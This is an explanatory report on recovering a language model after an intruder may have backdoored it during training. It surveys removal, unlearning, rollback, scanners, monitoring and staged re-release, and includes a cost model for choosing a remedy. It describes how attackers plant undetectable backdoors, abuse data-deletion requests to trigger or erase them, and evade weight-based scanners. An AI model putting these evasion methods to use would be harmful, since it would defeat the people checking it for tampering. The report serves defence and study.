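Iwahana and colleagues removed backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests, without finding the backdoors' triggers. They first planted a second, "dummy" backdoor that had the same effect but used a trigger they chose. They then trained the model to refuse harmful requests when the dummy trigger was present. This also weakened the original backdoor, probably because both relied on similar changes inside the model.

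The method used only 200 examples to plant the dummy and 200 to remove it, along with some examples of ordinary refusals. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three kinds of trigger, the attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The quality of ordinary answers rose slightly in Llama but fell in Mistral, from about 4.6 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale.

The main limitation is that engineers must know what the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The test of success was also fairly crude, because any answer without certain refusal phrases counted as a successful attack. A company that uses this method should keep the intermediate model out of its registry, because it contains an extra working backdoor.

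Bouger and colleagues found similar effects between backdoors with different purposes, but less consistently. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed a backdoor that switched it to French. Removing a backdoor that changed the text to capitals or to lower case suppressed the French one too. But backdoors that forced the model to output a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

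Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when both removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. The company couldn't make this comparison for an unknown backdoor, because it requires knowing the trigger. All the added triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form.

### Attackers who know the defence

An intruder can read about removal methods and test a backdoor against them before planting it. Tests that use only backdoors not designed to survive removal may therefore overstate how well a method works.

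The only one of these 2026 methods with reported results against such an attacker is for masked diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing them in order. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) hide each word of a prompt in turn to look for the trigger, a word that strongly affects the model's answer but has little connection with the rest of the prompt. After finding it, they train a copy of the model to match the original's predictions on 512 clean prompts. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1% across two attacks and four models.

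They also tried to evade their own detector, but it still caught triggers made of ordinary words or several words. When they trained a backdoor to avoid the changes in prediction that the detector measures, the backdoor became much less effective. These results are encouraging for detection, but they don't show how well removal would work on a backdoor designed to survive it. The method also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, which the company won't have if the intruder hasn't used the backdoor yet.

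| Method | What engineers need | Attack success before and after | Attackers who know the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The trigger | About 99% to 1.7% and 5% | Tested on previously published attacks |
| Iwahana and colleagues | The attack's purpose | 55–93% to 0–7% | Not tested |
| Bouger and colleagues | A known backdoor similar to the unknown one | From almost complete removal to almost no change | Describe a possible way to evade it |
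| Wang and colleagues | A prompt containing the trigger | 95% to 1% | Tested for detection |

A defence that works well against one set of backdoors may work poorly against another, even if the attacker has not tried to evade it. CROW, a 2025 method, trains a model so that its activations change smoothly from layer to layer. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, it reduced average attack success to 5% in one model but only to 63% in the other. Iwahana and colleagues found that it left attack success between 76% and 91% in Llama. The company should therefore be cautious about applying these percentages to its own model.

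### Unlearning identified poison

If engineers know which training examples the intruder planted, they can try unlearning, which changes the model to behave as if it had never trained on them. A common method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on those examples. Engineers usually train on clean examples as well, to limit the damage to the model's performance on other inputs.

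Training a model to avoid the attacker's answer doesn't teach it the right one, and can give the trigger a different effect, as Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. If a classifier gives the attacker's label *y* a probability *p*ᵧ, a step of gradient ascent on the error, −log *p*ᵧ, lowers the score for *y* and raises the score of every other label *k* in proportion to its probability, *p*ₖ. The other label that was already most likely therefore gains most, even if it is wrong.

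Suppose a mail filter sorts messages into inbox, promotions and spam. For a spam message containing the trigger, it assigns these folders probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Gradient ascent initially raises the promotions score three times as fast as the spam score, so the filter may end up sending the message to promotions. The measured attack success rate would then fall to zero because the message no longer reaches the inbox, but the trigger would still keep it out of the spam folder. Engineers should therefore check whether the trigger changes the model's answer at all.

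Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they contain the trigger. The training rewards the same answer and similar activations for both inputs, and penalises large changes to the weights. They report that this reduces the trigger's effect in tests on three text-classification datasets. Engineers still need the real trigger or a good reconstruction of it, and the method isn't guaranteed to work on other triggers.

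In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each one the exact set of poisoned examples and a fairly large computing budget. None of the methods reliably removed the effects across several kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and language models. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison can move a model's weights a long way, and in directions that training on clean data hardly affects.

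An investigation may find only some of the planted examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) studied this problem in image classifiers. Most methods worked well only when most of the altered data had been identified. Even retraining from scratch without the identified examples often failed, because the rest of the poison was still in the dataset. One method, which weakens the weights that matter most to the identified examples, could remove a backdoor when engineers had found only a small portion of the poison, but it did not work on every kind of altered data.

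For the company, this is another reason to drop every document from the intrusion before retraining, including those that engineers haven't identified as poisoned.

### Exact rollback compared with approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning can be done by rolling back to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any poisoned data, then repeating the later training on clean data. This is exact because the new model has never trained on the poison. Gradient ascent is approximate because it starts from the poisoned weights and is meant to reverse the poison's effects on them.

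*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, 2026) compared both on small models that control car chargers and solar panels in a simulated power grid. During 50 of the planned 3,000 rounds of training, an attacker replaced the correct settings with harmful ones, such as maximum charging power at all times. The table shows how often each model's outputs broke a physical limit, averaged over both kinds of equipment.

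| Model | Outputs that broke a limit |
|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.8% |
| Poisoned | 34.2% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 18.7% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for breaking physical limits | 1.4% |
| Rollback and repeated training | 2.8% |
| Full retraining | 0.9% |

After plain gradient ascent, the model passed the usual tests of unlearning. It no longer reproduced the attacker's settings, and its error on clean data was close to normal. But in a simulated day, the chargers still drew an average of 115 kilowatts instead of 27.

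The comparison was somewhat unfair to plain gradient ascent, because Haider and colleagues left out the physical limits when they trained that model on clean data afterwards, but included them in the other methods. The small differences between those other methods are uncertain. In a separate breakdown for the chargers, the average violation rate was 6.9% after rollback and 9.5% after full retraining, even though full retraining did better in the main table. Plain gradient ascent was clearly worst in both the breakdown and the main table.

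Rollback was also the fastest method for the chargers. It took 2 seconds, compared with 38 for gradient ascent with the physical limits, because it repeated only the 50 poisoned rounds. But in the example run, rollback means repeating 15 days of training on 1,000 GPUs, while approximate unlearning might take less than a day. In return for the extra computing time, the company would get a result that doesn't depend on finding every effect of the poison.

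Haider and colleagues' own method, unlike rollback, works without a checkpoint from before the attack. But it requires equations for what the equipment may safely do, and nobody has equivalent equations for a language model's answers.

They also tested SISA, a method that divides the training data among several separate models. If only one share is poisoned, engineers need to roll back only the model trained on it. This can save much of the work, but the organisation has to divide the data before the attack.

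### Recovery in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, every participant uses its own data to calculate an update to the model, and a server combines the updates. A malicious participant can poison the model by sending harmful updates.

After finding the malicious participants, the organiser could retrain the model from scratch without them, but the others would have to repeat all their work, and some may no longer be available. *FedRecover* (Cao et al.) proposes estimating most of the results of that work from records of the original training.

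The server keeps the model and every participant's update from each round. It then goes through the rounds again without the malicious participants, producing a new series of models. At round *t*, the new model *ŵ*ₜ differs from the original model *w*ₜ, so the old updates are no longer quite right. The server estimates what participant *i* would have sent as

*g*ᵢ(*ŵ*ₜ) ≈ *g*ᵢ(*w*ₜ) + *H*ₜ(*ŵ*ₜ − *w*ₜ),

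where *g*ᵢ(*w*ₜ) is the stored update and *H*ₜ is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how the update changes as the model changes. For a model with a single weight, suppose the participant sent 0.6 when the weight was 2.0, and its updates usually rise by 0.5 when the weight rises by 1. If the weight in the new model is 1.8, the server estimates an update of 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.2), or 0.5.

Errors in these estimates can build up, so the server requests real updates from participants at the beginning, at intervals and at the end. If it did this for the first 20 of 1,000 rounds, every twentieth round after that, and the last five, participants would have to compute updates in only 73 rounds.

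In *PDLRecover*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to networks of participants without a central server. Stored updates can reveal a participant's private data, so their method splits each update into coded pieces that are useful only when combined. They report that the recovered model performs about as well as a retrained one and takes much less time to produce.

The organiser must know which participants were malicious and have a complete history of updates that the intruder couldn't edit. For a model with 1 billion weights at 2 bytes each, a history of updates from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds would take up 200 terabytes. The method is also of little use in the example run, because an ordinary training cluster doesn't store a separate update for each source of data.

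### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. They considered a customer who pays a dishonest contractor to train a model. An intruder who controls a training cluster has much the same power as that contractor.

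One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary model and keeps the secret signing key. For each input, the checker treats one part as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it answers as usual.

Someone without the key can't forge a signature, so no realistic amount of testing would find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. The only assumption is that secure digital signatures exist, which people already assume when they sign software. But engineers who examine the model's weights may find the part that checks signatures.

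Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple networks that begin with a layer of random numbers. The attacker uses clean data and the normal training method, but chooses "random" numbers that contain a secret pattern. To tell them from truly random ones, engineers would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer, though nobody has proved this.

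This second construction doesn't cover the large networks behind modern language models. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues designed a backdoor for such networks that uses cryptography to stop engineers from activating it, even if they have all the weights. Engineers therefore can't find the backdoor by trying prompts, although they may still be able to detect it in other ways.

These results don't mean that every backdoor is undetectable, because an intruder who can only add documents to a dataset has much less control than the attacker in these proofs. But a company that suspects a capable intruder had full control of its training jobs can't treat a clean test result as proof that the model is safe. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also describe how to build a network whose backdoor survives it.

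Retraining doesn't require engineers to find the backdoor, but they should generate new random numbers on a clean machine. A replay that reuses random numbers the attacker chose would reproduce the backdoor and match the suspect checkpoint exactly.

### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that some backdoors can be removed even if nobody can detect them. Their methods assume that the model is right on most inputs and that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a straight line or a polynomial.

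Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input. An engineer wants the answer for 4 but fears that 4 is a trigger. The engineer picks a random number, say 10, asks the model about 14 and 10, and subtracts the second answer from the first. This gives 42 − 30 = 12, the right answer, without ever showing the model the number 4. In general, for a function *f* of this kind and a random number *r*,

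*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

If the inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock, *x* + *r* is just as random as *r*, so the attacker can't arrange for either to be a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each pair of questions has at most a 2% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. If the engineer repeats the process with 11 different random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is less than one in ten million.

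The engineer needs to know the general form of the correct answers but nothing about the attack. The method might suit a model that predicts a measurement from a few sensor readings. It doesn't suit a language model, because nobody knows a formula for recovering the answer to one question from the answers to two random ones. Such a simple prediction model also usually takes little compute to retrain, so the method is most useful when the company has lost the training data or can only send queries to someone else's model.

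### How cleanup can backfire

Removing a backdoor can damage the rest of the model. The removal method CROW did well against the backdoors in one of Kim and colleagues' models, but it reduced the model's capability by about 15% and raised its rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, another method, BEEAR, reduced one backdoor's success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's quality score fell from 5.3 to 1.6. Engineers should keep the original checkpoint so they can reverse the change.

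Unlearning can also activate a backdoor. Many organisations let people request the deletion of their data, partly because privacy law requires it, and attackers can exploit this. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) describe some attacks in which the attacker contributes both poisoned examples and others that hide their effect. The model appears normal until the attacker has the second set deleted. Arazzi and colleagues show that an attack can also work when the examples in the request are entirely clean, so checking the request for poison wouldn't reveal it. Their tests used small image datasets, and it isn't clear how well such attacks would work on a large language model.

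Exact retraining isn't a complete defence against these attacks. If the organisation deletes only the examples in the request and retrains on everything else, the poison remains in the training data, but the examples that hid its effect are gone. If investigators suspect the account that made the request, the organisation should remove everything that account contributed.

An attacker may also use a deletion request to destroy evidence. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed backdoors for image classifiers that largely disappear when the model unlearns a few chosen examples. The attacker could use the backdoor and then request the deletion of those examples, and investigators later examining the model might find nothing. During an investigation, the company should therefore save the current weights and a record of each deletion request before it changes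 the model.

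## Choosing a remedy for the model and returning it to service

The company in the example run now has clean machines, verified software and restored data, but it still has to choose a model. It can clean the day-55 checkpoint, restart training from day 40 or day 20, or start over from scratch. Restarting from an earlier point repeats more training but makes it less likely that the intruder's changes survive. How much retraining is justified depends on how much harm a compromised model could do.

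### A rule for comparing the options

For each option, the expected cost is

*E* = *C* + *pL*,

where *C* is the cost of the remedy, *p* is the chance that tampering remains in the model afterwards, and *L* is the loss if the company then uses a model that still contains it. The best option is the one with the smallest *E*.

The calculation needs two more probabilities, both invented. If an intruder had access during training, there is a 10% chance that they altered the model. If they did, there is a 50% chance that cleanup removes the alteration. The intruder certainly had access by day 41, so the cleaned day-55 checkpoint has a 10% × 50% = 5% chance of still being altered.

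For the other options, the company can use the investigators' estimates of when access began. They estimate a 20% chance that the intruder had access by day 40, so restarting from that day carries a risk of 20% × 10%, or 2%. The same calculation gives 0.5% for day 20 and 0.1% for the beginning. The $50,000 cleanup cost is also invented and mostly covers staff time.

All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

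| Option | Cost of remedy | Chance that tampering remains | Expected cost if *L* = 10 | *L* = 50 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the day-55 checkpoint | 0.05 | 5% | 0.55 | 2.55 | 5.05 | 15.05 |
| Restart from day 40 | 0.72 | 2% | 0.92 | 1.72 | 2.72 | 6.72 |
| Restart from day 20 | 1.68 | 0.5% | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.18 | 3.18 |
| Begin again | 2.64 | 0.1% | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.94 |

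Cleanup is cheapest if the possible loss is $10 million, day 40 at $50 million, day 20 at $100 million and beginning again at $300 million. Two options cost the same when

*L* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

The best choice changes from cleanup to the day-40 checkpoint at a loss of about $22 million (0.67 / 0.03), from day 40 to day 20 at $64 million (0.96 / 0.015), and from day 20 to starting over at $240 million (0.96 / 0.004). Using the day-55 checkpoint without treatment costs nothing but leaves a 10% risk, so it is cheaper than cleanup only if the loss would be under $1 million.

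The loss depends on what the model does. A compromised model that sorts internal documents might cost the company a few million dollars, while one that writes code for thousands of customers could cost far more. The estimate should include harm to customers and others, even if the company would never have to pay for it.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $300 million as equal to a certain loss of $3 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $300 million should restart from an earlier point than the rule suggests.

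### Delay, lost skills and guessed probabilities

The table leaves out the cost of a late release. Restarting from day 40 delays the model by 15 days, restarting from day 20 delays it by 35, and starting over delays it by 55. If each day of delay cost $50,000 in lost business, the points at which the best choice changes would roughly double, to $47 million, $131 million and $490 million. The company can reduce the cost of delay by serving an older known-good model while the new one trains.

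A rebuilt model may also lack something the old one had, such as knowledge from documents the company has dropped. Engineers have to repeat any later fine-tuning, and the result may be slightly better or worse than before. Cleanup can damage a model's skills too. *C* should include the cost of making up for any of these losses.

The probabilities can matter more than either of these costs, and the company has to guess them. If the chance that the intruder altered training were 30% instead of 10%, every remaining risk would triple. The best choice would then change at about $7 million, $21 million and $80 million.

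The 50% estimate for cleanup is especially uncertain. If it were 80%, the cleaned checkpoint would carry the same 2% risk as a restart from day 40 at a fraction of the cost, so there would be no reason to choose that restart. Some removal methods have done better than 80% against backdoors that researchers planted, but they have done much worse on other models or triggers.

The company can therefore compare the options across a range of values. Suppose the possible loss is $100 million and engineers think the chance of alteration is between 3% and 30%. Across that range, restarting from day 20 never costs more than $510,000 above the best option. Restarting from day 40 is the best option at 3%, but at 30% it costs $3.78 million more than the best option. The company can therefore choose day 20 without settling on an exact probability.

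Engineers can also combine remedies. Retraining from day 40 and then cleaning the model would cost $770,000 and, if cleanup halved the remaining risk, leave a 1% risk. At a loss of $100 million, the expected cost would be $1.77 million, less than for any single option in the table. However, cleanup might damage a model that is probably sound.

The figures for retraining are also valid only if the machines are clean. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the intruder can still reach the cluster and, as before, a 10% chance that an intruder with access alters training. This adds about half a percentage point to the risk of every restart, so retraining from the beginning would leave a risk of 0.6% instead of 0.1%. If the loss would be $100 million, the extra risk adds $500,000 to the expected loss. Rebuilding the cluster instead of cleaning it costs $96,000 more in idle GPUs, so it is worth doing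 if it removes most of that risk.

### What provenance records are worth

Now suppose an outside service has kept the company's complete provenance and login records from before the run where the intruder couldn't edit them. Investigators find nothing suspicious before day 41, so they cut their estimates of the chance that the intrusion began earlier by a factor of ten. The chance that the intruder was inside by day 40 falls from 20% to 2%, and the risk of restarting from that day falls from 2% to 0.2%.

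| Possible loss | Best option without the records | Best option with them | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Cleanup, $0.55 million | Cleanup, $0.55 million | None |
| $50 million | Day 40, $1.72 million | Day 40, $0.82 million | $0.90 million |
| $100 million | Day 20, $2.18 million | Day 40, $0.92 million | $1.26 million |
| $300 million | Begin again, $2.94 million | Day 40, $1.32 million | $1.62 million |

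At a loss of $100 million, the company can restart from day 40 instead of day 20, which saves 20 days and $1.26 million. The records don't change the risk in the cleaned checkpoint, because the intruder was certainly inside by day 41. They therefore strengthen the case for rebuilding, and restarting from day 40 becomes cheaper than cleanup once the loss reaches about $14 million instead of $22 million.

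The records might instead show that the intruder arrived on day 30. The company could then restart from day 29 for about $1.25 million, rather than the $1.68 million it would have paid to restart from day 20 without the records.

If the company expected an intrusion like this in one run out of ten, records that saved $1.26 million each time would be worth an average of $126,000 a run. That saving could pay for the outside service and for staff to check the records. But the tenfold cut is an assumption and may not hold, because a stolen token or a compromised worker machine can make even complete records misleading.

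### Comparing the restored model with an older one

Whichever option the company chooses, it should test the resulting model before anyone relies on it. Engineers can run the same tests on that model and on an older known-good one, such as the last version released before the intrusion, and compare the results.

An average test score can hide important changes in a model's behavior. *ToxScreen* includes roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and each kind has a matching clean model trained without the poison. The backdoored models' average scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's. But scores on one of those tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests lowered this score, while those that made its answers hostile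 raised it. Engineers should therefore check each test separately and investigate unexplained improvements as well as declines.

Scores also change during ordinary training. Engineers can measure how much by running the tests on the checkpoints from days 36 to 40. If the TruthfulQA score moved by one point over those days, a shift of eight points in the restored model needs an explanation, but if it moved by six, a shift of eight means much less. The company's older model will also have been trained differently from the restored one, so the comparison will be less precise than in *ToxScreen*.

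If the company has retrained the model, engineers can also compare the new model's answers with those of the quarantined day-55 checkpoint, which they should run on an isolated machine. Because the two models had similar training, unusually frequent disagreement on one topic may mean that the intruder changed the old model's behaviour on that topic. Engineers can then test the new model more closely there.

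If investigators already know some of what the intruder planted, engineers should add the trigger phrases from any poisoned documents, and close variations of them, to the test prompts. CoSAI's list of checks includes red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, and attempts to reproduce the attack.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure can show

If the restored model misbehaves on none of 3,000 test prompts, engineers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on such prompts is no higher than about 0.1%. At a failure rate of *q*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.1%. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 tests.

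A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If a trigger occurs in one in 10 million ordinary prompts, 3,000 tests have a 0.03% chance of including it. A model with a backdoor that works every time would almost certainly pass, and the intruder could put the trigger in every prompt they sent. Running more ordinary prompts is therefore a poor way to look for a backdoor, so scanners search for the trigger directly.

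### Backdoor scanners in 2025 and 2026

One of the strongest results so far comes from a Microsoft team. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
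2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Add pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts. A piece is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the answer becomes unusually predictable, or if it differs greatly from the normal answer.
4. Try the ten most suspicious pieces on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

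The scanner often doesn't need the whole trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, a false-negative rate of 12%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when they saw the trigger. In most misses, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

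Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two scanners from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the output the attacker wanted. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the model's prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, because a poisoned model tends to do so more readily than a clean one. The table covers four families of models with fixed-sentence backdoors.

| Scanner | What it needs | Share of backdoored models missed |
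|---|---|---|
| BAIT (2025) | A backdoor with a fixed output | 8% to 57% in three families; it didn't finish within 24 hours on the fourth |
| ICLScan (2025) | Knowledge of what the backdoor does | 33% to 100% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) | The model's weights | 0% to 33% |

Both older scanners did worse than their developers had claimed. But Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned these models themselves and compared the older scanners with their own, so an independent comparison would be better evidence.

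In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, far fewer than many models in use have.

Triggers that are not fixed phrases may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's main assumption but not the full scanner, which uses a special marker and hundreds of settings to draw out the poisoned examples.

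A trigger can be hard to identify even when it is on a list of candidates. *ToxScreen* tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on each model, and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. The planted trigger came first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Some of the backdoors didn't work well. In other models, many harmless-looking tokens had the same effect as the trigger, and in one case the real trigger ranked 345th. *ToxScreen* suggests treating a model as suspect if random strings can easily make it misbehave, even if nobody finds a trigger.

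### How much a clean scan should count

A clean scan can change the company's choice of remedy. Suppose the cleaned day-55 checkpoint had a 5% chance of still containing a backdoor, and a scanner that misses 12% of backdoors finds nothing in it. Before the scan, there was a 95% chance that the model was sound and would pass, and a 0.6% chance (5% × 12%) that it had a backdoor the scanner would miss. The remaining risk is therefore 0.6 / 95.6, or about 0.6%. If a surviving backdoor would cause a $100 million loss, cleanup would become the cheapest option.

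But if the scanner misses 80% of the backdoors this intruder might plant, the same calculation gives a remaining risk of 4%, so a clean scan barely lowers the risk. The company has to decide whether a miss rate that researchers measured on their own backdoors applies to the intruder's.

An intruder who knows how a scanner works may be able to evade it completely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a scanner that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted earlier version's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers respond to each token. It then compares the results with those from about five clean models to find tokens that stand out. In tests on two small language models, its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

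Khilar then tried to defeat the scanner. One attack trained the backdoor only into layers that the scanner doesn't read, and filled the layers it does read with unrelated changes. The scanner found none of the 16 triggers, and in the eight models where the filling was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Another attack penalised the model during training for showing the signal that the scanner checks for. The scanner again found nothing, while the backdoor and the model's ordinary answers were unaffected.

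Khilar tested this kind of scanner on brief fine-tuning of models with fewer than 1 billion weights. In the example run, the company could use the day-40 checkpoint as its trusted version, but 15 days of training on 1,000 GPUs would change the weights far more, so Khilar's results may not apply. Differences in how the clean and suspect models were trained can also cause false alarms. An early version of Khilar's detection test flagged two of six clean models for this reason, though correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both errors.

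Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test their scanner against an attacker trying to evade it. They point out that such an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful.

Scanners can also miss weak backdoors, even if the attacker knows nothing about scanners. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2019 to detect backdoors. In one round on language models, where each trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker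 triggers had made little difference to detection.

An attacker can keep trying a less reliable backdoor until it works, so the company should not assume that its intruder aimed for the high success rates common in research.

Scanners can also raise false alarms. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. If a scanner flags the restored model, engineers should try the suspected trigger on the older known-good model. If both models respond the same way, the behaviour probably predates the intrusion, although it may still need fixing.

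### Independent evaluators

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. After an intrusion, an organisation has good reasons to choose outsiders. The engineers who spent weeks on the recovery may be too ready to accept a good result, and an employee may have helped the intruder. The intruder may also have copied the organisation's usual tests and trained the model to pass them.

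TrojAI guarded against this last problem by keeping its test models secret. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, and the evaluators ran them on the secret models. A company can do something similar by letting the evaluators choose their own prompts and scanners and keep them private until the tests are over.

Using several scanners may help, since Reese and colleagues found that combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed those from a single team. The improvement was less consistent on models held back from the main tests. Detectors that rely on the same signal may miss the same backdoors, so it isn't safe to multiply their false-negative rates as if their errors were independent.

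Evaluators need the weights as well as the ability to send prompts, because scanners such as Microsoft's don't work without the weights. They can work on an isolated machine at the company, so that no further copy of the model leaves the building. They should also see the evidence behind the recovery, such as the outside record of the day-40 checkpoint's hash, because prompting the model can't show that the file is unchanged.

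### Returning the model in stages

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria for each phase and approval from the organisation's leaders at important points. The company should write the criteria before it sees the test results, because once customers are waiting, it will be under pressure to accept a result that falls just short of them. The table gives a possible plan for the example run, with invented thresholds.

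| Stage | Who uses the model | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | Engineers and evaluators | Hashes match the outside records; scores are within the agreed range; engineers have explained every scanner alarm |
| Shadow running | Nobody sees its answers, but it receives copies of real requests | Engineers have explained the main differences from the older model's answers |
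| Limited release | 1% of users | Two weeks pass without a serious incident; a practice return to the older model succeeds |
| Full release | Everyone | Closer monitoring continues for at least a year |

The plan should also name the person who can stop the release. In CoSAI's sample division of work, the incident commander has final responsibility for taking a model offline, and an engineer carries it out.

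A limited release is good at revealing ordinary faults, such as a tokeniser that doesn't match the new model, but it is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because the intruder can wait for the full release before using the trigger. The company should therefore limit what the model can do as well as who can use it. At first, the model could draft code but not install it, or suggest payments but not approve them. These limits reduce *L*. The company might use a cleaned model for low-risk work while it retrains a replacement for everything else.

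### Closer monitoring

CoSAI advises recording each prompt and answer, the model version that produced the answer, and any tools the model used. Engineers can use the version to detect a swapped model, and the tool records to spot an agent doing something its task didn't require. Keeping these logs outside the serving system also lets engineers search for earlier uses of a trigger discovered months later.

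Some monitoring can run while the model answers. Many services speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model guess the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats a drop in the share of accepted guesses as an alarm. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the large model's answer differs from the draft model's guesses, so the share falls. In tests on backdoors that almost always worked, this measure missed only 0.0% to 0.3% of the prompts with a trigger. Unlike a scanner, it doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, because the attacker supplies it.

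The draft model has to be clean. If it has learned the same backdoor, it will predict the malicious answer and the alarm may not go off. The company shouldn't train the draft on data from the intrusion or on text that a suspect checkpoint generated. Short answers cause false alarms, so engineers need to set the threshold using ordinary traffic.

A few weeks of monitoring would be too short to catch a patient attacker, who can use a backdoor later without staying in the network.

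### A tested way back

Perry and colleagues advise that a recovery checklist include steps for undoing the recovery, in case the plan fails. For a model, this means keeping an older known-good version ready to serve. The suspect day-55 checkpoint is the wrong choice for this fallback, even though it may be the company's most capable model.

Engineers should practise switching back to the older model with real traffic during the limited release. The older model may need its own tokeniser, prompts and search index, and the machines may no longer have room for it. If the switch takes ten minutes in practice, a backdoor could keep working for about that long after someone notices it. If no older version is good enough to use, the company could fall back on a simpler program or human staff.

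Engineers should also follow written criteria when deciding whether to switch back. An unexplained connection attempt from the model to an unknown address might justify an immediate switch, while a small fall in a quality score could wait for a review. They should save the model, its settings and its logs before changing anything, because the failure may be new evidence about the intrusion.

### Downstream users and derived models

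Returning one model to service doesn't remove suspect copies elsewhere. The company can use its lineage records to list every model that descends from a checkpoint saved on or after day 41, along with the products and customers that use each one.

The company should withdraw the derived models on this list, even if they pass their tests. Teams that fine-tuned a suspect checkpoint can then repeat the fine-tuning on the restored model. Perry and colleagues recommend marking compromised items clearly and adding tests that stop anyone from bringing them back. For models, the registry and the serving system can reject any file whose hash is on a list of withdrawn models. That list needs a separate entry for each derived file.

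When notifying customers, the company should give the names and hashes of the suspect files and the dates it supplied them, so that customers can find the model in their own systems. It should also tell them what the intruder may have changed and what to use instead. If the company doesn't yet know whether the intruder altered the model, it should say so before the investigation ends, so that customers can turn off the model's access to sensitive systems in the meantime. Customers should also test the replacement, because a retrained model may answer differently even if both versions are sound.

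If the company published the weights, it can remove them from its own page but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. It should leave the warning and the hashes online permanently, so anyone who finds an old copy years later can identify it.
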